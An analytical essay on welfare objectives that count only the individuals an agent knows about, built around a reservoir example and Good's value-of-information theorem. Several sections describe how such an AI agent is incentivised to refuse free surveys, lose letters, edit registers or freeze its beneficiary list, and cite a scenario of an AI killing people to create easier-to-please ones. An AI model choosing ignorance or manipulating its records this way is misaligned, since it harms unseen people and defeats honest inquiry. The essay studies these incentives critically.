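# Welfare objectives that count only the individuals an agent knows about

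## Objectives that count only the individuals an agent knows about

A welfare objective ranks actions by how well off they leave certain individuals, called its beneficiaries. Utilitarian ethics, cost-benefit analysis, the duties of trustees and some designs for artificial agents all work roughly like this. Each must specify who its beneficiaries are. An *all-affected objective* counts everyone who exists, and if the agent is unsure whether someone exists, it weights that person's welfare by the probability that they do. A *known-only objective* counts only the individuals the agent knows about.

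A known-only objective behaves differently from an all-affected one because its beneficiaries depend on what the agent knows, which the agent can partly control. The agent can skip an inquiry, look only where it expects convenient answers, or delete a record. Each of these can change whom it serves, and some can raise its score. A known-only objective can nonetheless look like a practical approximation to an all-affected one, because nobody can act for people they have never heard of.

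Work on this subject is spread across decision theory, formal research on agents that learn their objectives, population ethics, the law of trusts and of deliberate ignorance, and experiments on people and AI models. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) criticizes computer science for having "under-theorized" loyalty and the position of third parties, two central concerns of the law of agency. An objective that counts only known individuals raises both issues, because it requires complete loyalty to those individuals and gives no weight to anyone else.

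### Expected value and the two sums

Both objectives are based on expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it: EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o). In the entry's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

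Put welfare in place of utility and the two objectives come out as follows.

All-affected value of A = Σ P(i exists) × (expected welfare of i under A, if i exists), over every possible individual i.

Known-only value of A = the same sum, but only over individuals i in the known set K.

Some versions divide the second sum by the number of people in K. This changes no rankings while K stays the same, but it can once the agent can make K larger or smaller. Both sums also make the large assumption that welfare has a common scale, on which ten units mean as much for one person as for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility measures only a person's own preferences, there is no clear way to compare one person's units with another's. Since both objectives make this assumption, it cannot explain why they disagree.

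K remains to be defined. For these objectives, an agent knows about someone when it gives that person's existence a probability above some threshold. Some philosophers similarly propose that believing something is just being confident enough of it. *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva, 2024) reports little agreement on how confident is enough, beyond a figure somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and some dispute over whether the figure varies with context.

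With a threshold, a small difference in probability can decide whether a person counts. If the threshold is 0.9, a person whose existence has probability 0.91 counts at nearly full weight, while a person at 0.89 doesn't count at all. The list as a whole can also be unreliable even if each person on it passes the threshold. Silva calculates that twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have about a 0.28 chance of all being true. An agent with twelve such beneficiaries on its list should therefore expect that at least one of them does not exist. Some philosophers would also say that statistics alone, short of certainty, never make it rational to believe something outright, however much confidence they justify. On their view, if 95 percent of similar valleys are inhabited, an agent may rightly be 95 percent sure of finding people in a valley, but it would still be irrational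 to believe outright that anyone lives there. The threshold definition ignores this distinction, which keeps it simple but may make it count too much as knowledge.

### The reservoir example

The following fictional case is used to compare the objectives, and the calculations are the author's own. An agent manages a reservoir above a town. It knows about the 100 townspeople and gives a probability of 1/2 to there also being a settlement of 50 people downstream. It can choose *Divert* or *Share*. *Divert* sends the water to the town, which gives each townsperson +10 and each person downstream, if there are any, −30. *Share* lets part of the water flow downstream, which gives each townsperson +6 and each person downstream 0. A free survey would show whether the settlement exists, but for now the agent decides without it.

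| | Total welfare if the settlement exists | Total welfare if it does not | All-affected value | Known-only value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divert | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

An agent with the all-affected objective chooses Share, by 600 to 250. An agent with the known-only objective chooses Divert, by 1,000 to 600. The 50 people stay out of the known set because a probability of 1/2 is not above any threshold in the range Silva describes.

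The two agents hold the same beliefs. The one that diverts would give the correct odds about the settlement if asked, but its objective doesn't use them. For the same reason, the size of the harm doesn't affect its choice. If the harm were −3,000 instead of −30, the known-only value of Divert would still be 1,000.

Whether the agents disagree depends on the settlement's probability, *p*. The all-affected value of Divert is 1,000 − 1,500*p*, which equals 600 when *p* is 4/15, or about 0.27. Below that, both agents divert. Once *p* passes the threshold, the 50 people enter the known set and both agents share. With a threshold of 0.9, the agents disagree when *p* is between about 0.27 and 0.9, a range that covers most of the cases in which a sensible person would say they were unsure.

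Population records often miss people who live around real dams. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compares the numbers of people whom authorities reported resettling for 307 dam projects in 35 countries with five population maps of the same land. Every map undercounted these people overall, the best by 53 percent and the worst by 84 percent. The worst map showed almost nobody in several areas from which authorities had reported moving more than a thousand people. China accounts for 203 of the 307 projects, and the data stop at 2010, by which time the best map's shortfall had narrowed to about 32 percent. The resettled people also lived on the land that the reservoirs flooded, not downstream. Even so, a planner who drew up a known set from one of these maps would have left out a large part of the rural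 population, without anyone having chosen to exclude them.

### Why anyone would write such an objective

These objectives are attractive mainly because a list of individuals is easy to write down. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Hibbard (2015) averages utility over a set of humans that the designers can specify by "an explicit list".

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to define the total welfare of every agent that ever exists in a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a universe is labelled as a person, so Oesterheld takes every finite pattern of cells at every time step and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the pattern has each possible utility function as its goal. The pattern's welfare is the average of these utility functions, weighted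 by their probabilities, and the objective adds up the welfare of all patterns at all times. Patterns that are not agents should not count, because their most probable goal is a constant function, which is indifferent to everything. Someone still has to choose the prior probabilities. The sum can also diverge, and its value can depend on the order of addition. Oesterheld presents the method as a first step and says that it is not immediately applicable.

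A designer who has to run a reservoir and has a municipal register will probably use the register as the list of individuals to count. But the comparison is a little unfair to the all-affected objective, because most of Oesterheld's difficulty comes from deciding what counts as an individual with welfare, and anyone who compiles a list has already decided that without writing it down. In the reservoir example, the all-affected objective needs only a probability for the settlement and an estimate of the harm.

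Known-only objectives can also arise unintentionally. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers agents that learn a model of their environment and have a utility function that refers to things in that model. The designer's specifications must match structures the agent has learned. If they match nothing, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a match appears. The utility function cannot refer to someone who is absent from the model. A model that assigns some probability to the settlement's existence avoids this problem, but one that contains only the agent's best guess about the world does not.

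Rules for human agents come close to known-only objectives too. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) start from the legal idea of a fiduciary, an agent with a duty of loyalty and care towards a principal. In their procedure, the designer studies the context, identifies the system's principals and assesses their best interests, and only then makes the system loyal to those interests. Identifying the principals naturally produces a list of beneficiaries. Under the *Trustee Act 1925*, trustees in England and Wales who have advertised for claims and waited out the notice period may distribute property "having regard only to the claims" of which they then had notice.

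Designers of technology also limit whose interests they consider. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), practitioners of participatory design are expected to identify "key" stakeholders and prioritise their concerns, while value-sensitive design also recognises indirect stakeholders, the many people a system can affect even if they never use it. Critics respond that with so broad a category, designers can overlook marginalised groups. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter list if the list includes those groups.

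OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models' aims in other ways. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models instead follow a chain of command, though the same document gives preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of its aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to help society as well as its users and the people it acts for. Both documents leave room for people the model has never identified, so neither sets a known-only objective. A deployed agent may not be able to work out who those people are, however. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that current agentic systems have no explicit model of whom they serve and whom their actions might affect.

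### When the agent reads the list

The known set changes as the agent learns, so a known-only objective must specify when the agent reads the set. With a *fixed index*, the agent reads the set once, at the start. With a *moving index*, it reads the set again at each decision and judges all of that decision's consequences by the welfare of the individuals in the set when it decides. With an *end-read index*, the objective counts the individuals in the set at the end of the episode, and it counts them for the whole episode.

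Suppose the reservoir agent sets the gates in spring and again in autumn, with the same payoffs each time, and in summer it receives a letter from 50 people downstream. Under a fixed index, the letter has no effect, and the agent diverts in both seasons and scores 2,000. Under a moving index, the agent diverts in spring and plans to do the same in autumn, but by then the known set has grown to 150 people. For those 150, Divert is worth −500 and Share is worth 600, so the agent drops its plan and shares. Under an end-read index, all 150 people count for the whole year, so diverting in spring adds −500 to the final score, whatever the agent knew at the time. An end-read agent therefore has to forecast in spring whom it will know about by autumn.

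The closest precedent is a blog post about objectives that depend on who exists, not on who the agent knows about. Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, compares three utility functions for a very capable AI meant to satisfy people's preferences. If the AI adds up the satisfaction of everyone who exists in the resulting history of the world, it might do best by killing everyone alive and creating people who are easier to please. Counting the people who exist at the time of each decision avoids that problem, but then the AI's goals change as people are born and die. Dai argues that an AI able to modify itself would notice this immediately and freeze the list at the present date, because that serves its current goals. The AI would then be consistent, but the preferences of whoever was alive at one arbitrary moment would shape the whole future.

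The reservoir agent with a moving index is in the same position. If it foresees the letter in spring, it also foresees that it will switch to Share in autumn, which it counts in spring as wasting 400 units of the townspeople's welfare. It would therefore prefer to bind itself to a fixed index. One commenter on Dai's post objected that only a badly programmed AI would make such a swap, since a utility function that varies over time and a frozen copy of it are different functions. The objection holds for an agent that judges each future decision by the list it will have by then, but not for one that judges the whole future by today's list, which is the kind of agent a moving index produces.

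The choice of index also determines whether the objective fits the standard model of choice with incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, rewards depend on the state of the world, and the agent sees only observations that bear on that state. The agent evaluates actions by their expected reward, which is always linear in its probabilities. The all-affected value of Divert, 1,000 − 1,500*p*, has this form, as does the fixed-index value, which is constant at 1,000. Under a moving index with a threshold of 0.9, the value of Divert stays at 1,000 until *p* reaches 0.9 and then drops abruptly to about −350, which cannot happen if rewards depend only on the state of the world.

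Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs can express an objective that counts only the individuals the agent knows about. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (2021) describes such rewards as more general than the usual kind and uses them for a benign purpose, to let a planner reason about its own future uncertainty. However, *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that some decision problems over beliefs have solutions that are not optimal for any ordinary POMDP. Results about ordinary POMDPs may therefore fail for an agent that counts only known individuals.

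### Incentives over learning, counting and existence

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define "incentive" precisely. They draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows run from the agent's decision, through facts about the world, to its utility. A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect users' opinions and the opinions affect clicks, so the system may raise its score by shifting opinions, which its designers did not want.

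A known-only objective can create three kinds of incentive. One is to influence who gets counted. The agent's choices can affect its score by changing which individuals it knows about, much as posts can affect clicks by changing opinion. For example, the agent could lose a letter or add a name to the register. Another is to influence who exists, if the agent's management of the water affects whether the settlement survives or how many children the townspeople have.

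The remaining kind concerns what to learn, and it fits the framework awkwardly. Everitt and colleagues test for value of information by comparing the best the agent can do with and without an observation, using the same utility function in both cases. But an observation that lifts 50 people over the threshold changes whose welfare a moving or end-read agent adds up. The usual guarantee that a free survey cannot leave a rational agent worse off, by its own measure, then no longer follows.

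## When free information lowers an objective's expected value

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it decides. This guarantee can fail for an agent with a known-only objective, and the steps of Good's short proof show which assumption such an objective violates.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation, which will have exactly one of several possible results. The proof has three steps, which Torsell (2024) sets out in full in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

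1. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result E, weighted by how probable each result is. Choosing now is therefore worth the maximum of an average: max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A given E).
2. If the agent looks first, it will take whichever act is best given the result. It doesn't yet know the result, so looking is worth the average of the maxima: Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A given E).
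3. Let A* be the act the agent would choose now. Whatever the result, A* is still available afterwards, so the best act after that result is at least as good as A*. This holds for every result, so it holds on average, and the second quantity is never smaller than the first.

Looking is strictly better unless some single act would be best after every result.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) presents the idea as a table with a column for each result, and the reservoir example fits the same layout. The figures below are for the all-affected objective. These and all later figures for the reservoir are again the author's own calculations.

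| | Survey finds the settlement (1/2) | Survey finds nobody (1/2) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divert | −500 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Best act in each column | 600 | 1,000 | 800 |

An agent that decides now picks a row and expects that row's average, which is at most 600. An agent that surveys first learns which column is the right one, picks the best entry in it, and expects 800, so the survey is worth 200.

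Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives the analogy of a US government that wants to maximise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, because the government could give every state the same regime.

The theorem concerns expected value, so an agent can still be unlucky. In an example from Bradley and Steele, a coin toss selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and one full of white. A bet wins 3 if the next marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Betting blind has an expected value of 1, and learning which urn it is before deciding raises that to 1.5. But half the time the agent learns that it is the white urn, declines the bet and gets nothing.

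Ramsey and Hosiasson anticipated Good. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note he wrote in the 1920s, considered the advantage an agent can expect when it is unsure of a proposition and acts as well as it can. He showed that a graph of this advantage against the proposition's probability curves upwards, and inferred that free knowledge has positive value unless it is irrelevant. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag, where red coins land heads with probability 0.8, blue coins with probability 0.3, and the coins in the bag average 0.5. A bettor who sees each coin's colour can expect to do at least as well as one who knows only the average, because she can still place any bet that suits the average. Unlike Good's argument, Hosiasson's covers only a series of repeated bets and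 assumes that each kind of coin turns up as often as its probability implies.

Good also applied his theorem to evidence that an agent already has. He treated this evidence as a record and consulting it as another observation, which is worth making whenever it is almost free. If a known-only objective gives an agent a reason to refuse a survey, it can give the agent the same reason not to open a file it already has.

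### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes several of the proof's assumptions explicit, and later critics have added to them. The main ones are these:

- The observation costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Making the observation doesn't alter the facts that matter to the decision. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
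- The agent has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility.
- The possible results exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the act that is best by its present standards. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson from an experiment and then picks the worst act available.
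- The value of an act in a given state does not depend on what the agent has observed.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes the last assumption as U(A and S and E) = U(A and S), where S is the state and E the result. This means that getting the result does not itself change the utility of doing A in state S. In most decisions, the assumption seems obviously true. For example, an umbrella keeps a walker equally dry whether or not she checked the forecast. But it is the assumption that a known-only objective is most likely to violate.

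### The reservoir survey under each index

Under the end-read index, if the agent skips the survey, the known set still contains only the 100 townspeople at the end, so Divert scores 1,000. If the agent surveys and finds the settlement, 150 people count. Divert would then score −500, so the agent shares and scores 600. If it finds nobody, it diverts and scores 1,000. Surveying therefore scores 800 on average, compared with 1,000 for not surveying, so the value of the survey is −200.

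The objective violates the assumption in Schwarz's equation. If the settlement exists, Divert scores 1,000 when the agent never looked and −500 when it did, although the water goes to the same place and the same 50 people suffer the same harm.

With a fixed index, only the 100 townspeople ever count. The agent diverts regardless of the survey's result and scores 1,000 with or without the survey, so the survey is worth 0. Good's theorem holds with equality here because no result could change the agent's choice.

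A moving index again gives the survey a net value of −200, but for a different reason. As with the summer letter, the agent foresees that if it finds the settlement, its informed successor will share, which gives the townspeople 600 instead of the 1,000 they could have had. To the present agent, which counts only the townspeople, surveying is worth 800 and staying ignorant is worth 1,000. This case violates the assumption that the agent will later choose the act that is best by its present standards. Although the successor's beliefs are accurate, the successor looks to the present agent a little like Skyrms's compulsive loser. If the agent could bind its successor to divert, the survey's net value would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to refuse it.

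The two figures of −200 match only because sharing leaves the people downstream at exactly 0. If sharing gave each of them +2, an end-read agent that found the settlement would score 700 by sharing, and the survey would be worth −150. Under a moving index, the survey would still be worth −200 because the present agent gives no weight to the extra 100 units.

Given these figures, the all-affected agent would sacrifice up to 200 units of welfare to get the survey. An agent with an end-read or moving index would sacrifice up to the same amount to prevent it, even if someone else offered to do all the work of surveying.

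### Why a threshold makes the difference

The theorem has a geometrical version, which shows more generally which objectives are safe. A function is convex if a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. De Lara (2026) explains in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that the expected utility of each act is a linear function of the agent's probabilities. At each point, the best value the agent can achieve is the highest of these functions, and the highest of several linear functions is always convex. An observation replaces the agent's present probabilities with one of several possible later sets, which average out to the present one. Because the best value is convex, its average over the later sets can't be lower than its value at the present one, so information never has negative value.

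This version assumes very little about the observation. Skyrms uses it to extend Good's theorem to agents who can't say in advance what they will learn, or who will only think, as long as they expect their later probabilities to equal their present ones on average.

In the reservoir example, if the settlement exists with probability *p*, the best all-affected value is the higher of 1,000 − 1,500*p* and 600. Its graph is convex, sloping down to 600 and then staying flat. Under an end-read index with a threshold of 0.9, the graph stays at 1,000 until *p* reaches 0.9 and then drops to 600. A straight line between its endpoints passes below most of it.

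A survey that settles the question is worth 1,000 − 400*p* before it takes place, under either objective. The value of deciding without it differs:

| Probability of the settlement | Value with the survey | All-affected value without it | End-read value without it | Value of the survey, all-affected | Value of the survey, end-read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 960 | 850 | 1,000 | +110 | −40 |
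| 0.50 | 800 | 600 | 1,000 | +200 | −200 |
| 0.80 | 680 | 600 | 1,000 | +80 | −320 |
| 0.89 | 644 | 600 | 1,000 | +44 | −356 |
| 0.91 | 636 | 600 | 600 | +36 | +36 |

Below the threshold, the survey lowers the end-read agent's expected value by 400*p*, so the loss is largest when the agent is almost sure that somebody is there. Just above the threshold, the agent already counts the people downstream, and the survey raises expected value because it might show that they don't exist. A moving index gives the same figures for this survey.

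Replacing the threshold with a smoother weighting doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent gave the people downstream a weight of *p*² instead of *p*, so that it merely undercounted improbable people. At *p* = 0.1, diverting without a survey would be worth 985, and surveying first would be worth 960. The survey would have negative value whenever *p* was below 4/15. Weighting people by exactly the probability that they exist keeps the value of each act linear in *p*, which the theorem requires.

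Once convexity fails, a less informative survey can also be worth more than a more informative one. Suppose *p* is 0.91 and the only available survey covers a fifth of the valley, so it has a one-in-five chance of finding the settlement if it exists. The survey will find nothing with probability 0.818, and *p* will then fall to 0.89, just below the threshold. This survey is worthless to an all-affected agent, which will share regardless of the result. It is worth about +327 to an end-read agent, compared with +36 for a complete survey, because if it finds nothing, the agent stops counting 50 people who are still 89 percent likely to exist. An agent that can choose its survey can therefore influence whom it will count. A moving-index agent would refuse this survey, which is worth about −765 to it, because it already counts the people downstream and can foresee that its successor probably won't.

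### Other cases in which ignorance pays

Philosophers have found many exceptions to Good's theorem, but only some work the same way as the reservoir. The closest is a case that Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes the suspense. If she first read a plot summary, she would learn who the villain is and prefer the biography, so she rationally declines the summary. As with the end-read index, the value of an act depends on what the agent has learned.

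Bradley and Steele would say that the plot summary isn't free, because knowing the plot directly changes how good the outcomes are. By that definition the survey isn't free for an end-read agent either, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to that agent. The definition is reasonable, but the two cases still differ. The plot summary reduces the reader's enjoyment, whereas if the reservoir agent diverts either way, the survey leaves nobody worse off and changes only the score.

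Schwarz's analysis of the novel shows why treating the agent's knowledge as part of the state of the world doesn't repair the theorem. The reader's enjoyment depends on her not knowing who the villain is, and hardly at all on who it is. The novel is just as good if the butler did it, but finding that out spoils it. Likewise, Divert scores 1,000 if the settlement exists but the agent never learns of it. If the state includes the agent's knowledge, the value of each act depends only on the state, but observing then changes the state, which the theorem also rules out.

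The moving index is related to a different set of arguments. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that rationality can require an agent to reject free, relevant information if the agent is unsure that it will update its beliefs correctly. The reservoir agent expects its successor to update correctly but doesn't share the successor's goals. In both cases, the agent declines to inform someone whose decision it doesn't trust.

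Agents with imprecise probabilities can also want to avoid free information because of how they would choose after learning it. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn was selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterward, it has no idea how many of that urn's marbles are black, so its probability for black covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value would then decline the bet and get 0. If it foresees this, it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was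 selected. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that an agent whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probability measures can be better off ignoring relevant information. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, which allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

Ahmed and Salow describe a similar case involving people whose aversion to risk violates expected utility theory. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people prefer $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 to $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, many of the same people prefer the second, which now guarantees $1 million. Learning whether the number is above 11 removes the difference between the two choices, so in at least one of them, anyone with these preferences can foresee becoming willing to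 take an option they now reject.

Like the moving-index agent, these agents foresee making a choice that they now disapprove of. Their conflict comes from their attitude to uncertainty, whereas the reservoir agent's comes entirely from the change in its list of people. The reservoir agent has exact probabilities and follows expected utility theory for any given list.

Other exceptions have nothing to do with the known set. In a second case from Ahmed and Salow, a single hand points to one of 60 unmarked positions on a clock face, and a glance reveals its position only to within one place on either side. Someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or the same price for a bet that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is in an odd position, two of the three possibilities left after a glance are even, so the bet on even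 seems worth buying, but it loses. The reverse happens if the position is even, so looking leads to a certain loss of 60 cents. This happens because the possible results of the glance overlap, whereas the complete reservoir survey gives one of two results that exclude each other.

In another group of cases, the decision to look is evidence about the state of the world. Schwarz imagines a predictor who put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you'll take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you'll become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your current estimate. The reservoir example doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will do.

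Some exceptions arise from unusual probabilities. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can fail for imprecise probabilities, "improper" probabilities (which don't add up to 1), and probabilities that don't add up in the normal way over infinitely many possibilities. The last two don't arise in the reservoir example, which has only two possible states.

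Ahmed and Salow propose that, instead of following Good's advice, an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, even if it never learns the answer. For example, it might program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of silver and another if it isn't. This can't do harm, because the agent can still choose a program that places the same bet either way.

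A known-only agent has no objection to this advice. An automatic gate, for example, could detect whether the settlement exists and divert or share accordingly, without reporting what it found. An all-affected agent would set the gate to share if the settlement exists and to divert if it doesn't, and would gain 200, as it would from the survey. An end-read or moving-index agent would set it to divert in both cases and would neither gain nor lose. The agent objects only to being informed. The advice doesn't help the people downstream, because the agent doesn't want its act to depend on whether they exist.

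### People the agent has never thought of

The calculations so far assume that the agent assigns a probability *p* to the settlement's existence. An agent that had never considered that anyone might live downstream would have no *p*. Its all-affected calculation would leave out the 50 people, just as its known-only calculation does, so it would divert under both objectives. Weighting people by probability therefore protects only those whose existence the agent has considered possible, however unlikely it thinks they are.

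The incentive to avoid looking has the same limit. The survey lowers an end-read agent's expected value by 400*p*, which approaches zero as *p* does. An agent that doesn't suspect there are people it doesn't know about has no reason to refuse a survey, unless it has noticed that surveys tend to find new people.

Philosophers use the term *awareness growth* for when an agent comes to consider a possibility it had not considered before. London and Mohseni review several accounts of it. In Richard Bradley's account, an agent that adds new possibilities or divides old ones more finely keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. If it thought a drought twice as likely as a flood, it still does after it thinks of the settlement. Steele and Stefánsson add that when an agent anticipates growth in its awareness, its present probabilities should match those it expects to have afterward.

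Another device is a catch-all, a single entry that stands for everything the agent hasn't thought of. London and Mohseni mention it as a way to represent acts the agent has yet to consider, and an all-affected agent could use a similar entry for people. If the reservoir agent's model leaves out the settlement, Divert leads Share by 400, so the expected harm in Divert's catch-all would have to exceed 400 to change the decision. A one-in-ten chance of a harm greater than 4,000 would be enough. Any such figure is partly guesswork, but past experience, such as the undercounts around earlier dams, could support it.

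London and Mohseni's own results concern whether an agent that is unsure of its values should act on its current values or refine them first. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits both.

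The theorem for a single agent takes the act that currently seems best and splits it into two more specific versions. It says that the agent should expect to gain by doing this, under these conditions:

- The agent's present valuation of the act equals the valuation it expects to have after refining it. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
- The agent thinks it possible that the two versions differ in value.
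- The agent gives each version some probability.
- Refining costs nothing, or very little.

The proof resembles Good's. The better of two versions is worth at least as much as any average of them, and more if they differ. The expected average equals the agent's current estimate of the act's value, by the reflection principle, so the expected value of the better version must be higher. Suppose there are two equally likely ways to share the reservoir's water, by day and by night, and the agent expects one to be worth 500 and the other 700. Sharing is worth 600 on average, but an agent that works out which way is better can get 700. If each refinement reduces the value by a fixed amount and the gains steadily diminish, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

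London and Mohseni prove related results for conflicts between people. In bargaining, for instance, both sides can expect to do better by refining their values if they might turn out to care about different aspects of what they are dividing. The example of sharing by day or night suggests that much of the gain comes from having more specific options to choose from. The theorem doesn't show that refined values are better in any other way.

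It also gives no general reason to think that a known-only agent would want to reconsider its list. A test like the reflection principle compares an agent's current valuation of Divert with the average it expects its later valuations to have. The all-affected agent values Divert at 250 before the survey and will value it at either −500 or 1,000 afterwards, which average 250. The end-read agent values Divert at 1,000 beforehand, yet it also expects its later valuations to average 250. London and Mohseni limit their theorem to cases where an agent specifies its existing commitments more precisely, which excludes changes in its preferences. If the agent treats its list as a provisional estimate of who is affected, thinking about who is missing can count as specifying those commitments. If the list defines whose welfare matters, each new name changes the agent's goal, and the theorem doesn't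 apply.

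## Knowing that someone is affected without knowing who

An agent can be certain that 50 people live downstream without knowing who any of them are. Philosophers call a belief that somebody fits a description *de dicto*, and a belief about a particular individual *de re*. The threshold definition of the known set doesn't specify which kind of belief an agent needs before it counts a person. It uses the probability that the person exists, which depends on how the agent picks that person out. If the settlement exists, "the oldest person in the settlement" almost certainly exists too, but a name and birth date that the agent made up would almost certainly match nobody there.

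Suppose the reservoir agent learns for certain that the settlement exists, but not whether it is on the east bank or the west. Each is equally likely, and Divert would do the same harm on either. If the agent keeps a single entry for "the people downstream", it gives them a probability of 1, counts 150 people and chooses Share, which scores 600 against −500 for Divert. If it keeps a separate entry for each bank, each gets a probability of 1/2. Neither passes a threshold of 0.9, so the agent counts only the townspeople and chooses Divert, which scores 1,000 against 600 for Share. The agent's choice therefore changes with how it groups people into entries, even though its beliefs are the same. The all-affected objective recommends Share with either grouping, because a 1/2 chance of losing 1,500 on each bank gives a total expected loss of 1,500.

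A free survey could reveal which bank the settlement is on. An all-affected agent would gain nothing from it, because it will share anyway. But for an end-read or moving-index agent that files by site, the survey would be worth −400, because whatever the result, the agent would then count 50 more people and share.

### Identified and statistical lives

*The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, distinguishes an identified life, the life of a known person who needs help now, from a statistical life, the life of someone the decision-maker can't pick out. Schelling remarked that many people would mail small change to prolong a six-year-old girl's life until Christmas, but few would respond to news that, without a sales tax, hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more people would die.

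Small and Loewenstein found in 2003 that people were more generous when the recipient had already been chosen, even if they knew they would never learn anything about that person. Similarly, the philosopher John Broome observed in 1978 that people object much more strongly to a construction project that endangers identified people than to one that will almost certainly kill someone, though nobody knows who.

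Some people, like the 50 people downstream, are unidentified only because nobody has looked. Others are unidentified because no available test could pick them out. In some cases there may be no fact about who was affected, for example about which children would have died without a mass vaccination.

Johann Frick defends giving priority to identified people, starting from the idea that an act should be justifiable to each person it affects, given what the decision-maker knows. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine A prevents every death, but the virus still paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine B gives each child a 0.999 chance of a full recovery and a 0.001 chance of death. B is the better gamble for every child, so the doctors can justify it to each of them, although about 1,000 will die. Now suppose the doctors know which 1,000 children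 B will fail to protect. Those children have a very strong complaint against B, and on Frick's view the doctors should use A.

On this view, it is hard to decide when the doctors count as knowing. Suppose a genetic test could identify the 1,000 children. According to Frick, the doctors must choose as if they had the results if the test is simple and free, but they may use B if it is slow or expensive. A new laboratory method that made the test simple and free could therefore make a permissible policy wrong. Still, Frick's condition about free tests prevents the most obvious abuse. The reservoir agent could not use its ignorance of the settlement as an excuse, because the survey is free.

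Norman Daniels argues instead that it is worse for one person to bear a concentrated risk than for several people to share it. Suppose Alice and one of four other women will die without help. An agent can save either Alice or the other woman, whoever she is. Alice faces certain death, while each of the four has a 3/4 chance of surviving anyway, so Daniels would give Alice priority. Caspar Hare replied in 2012 that people who die are not much better off for having had a good chance of living. Daniels's principle also doesn't always favour identified people. If all five women would otherwise die, and the agent could save either Alice or one of the other four at random, spreading the chance among four people would seem fairer than giving all of it to Alice.

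Hare thought identification could matter, but only when there is no fact about whom the alternative would have saved. In those cases, saving the identified person does a great deal for her, while the alternative only improves the odds for several people. But Hare would still save two statistical lives over one identified life, so identification does little more than break ties.

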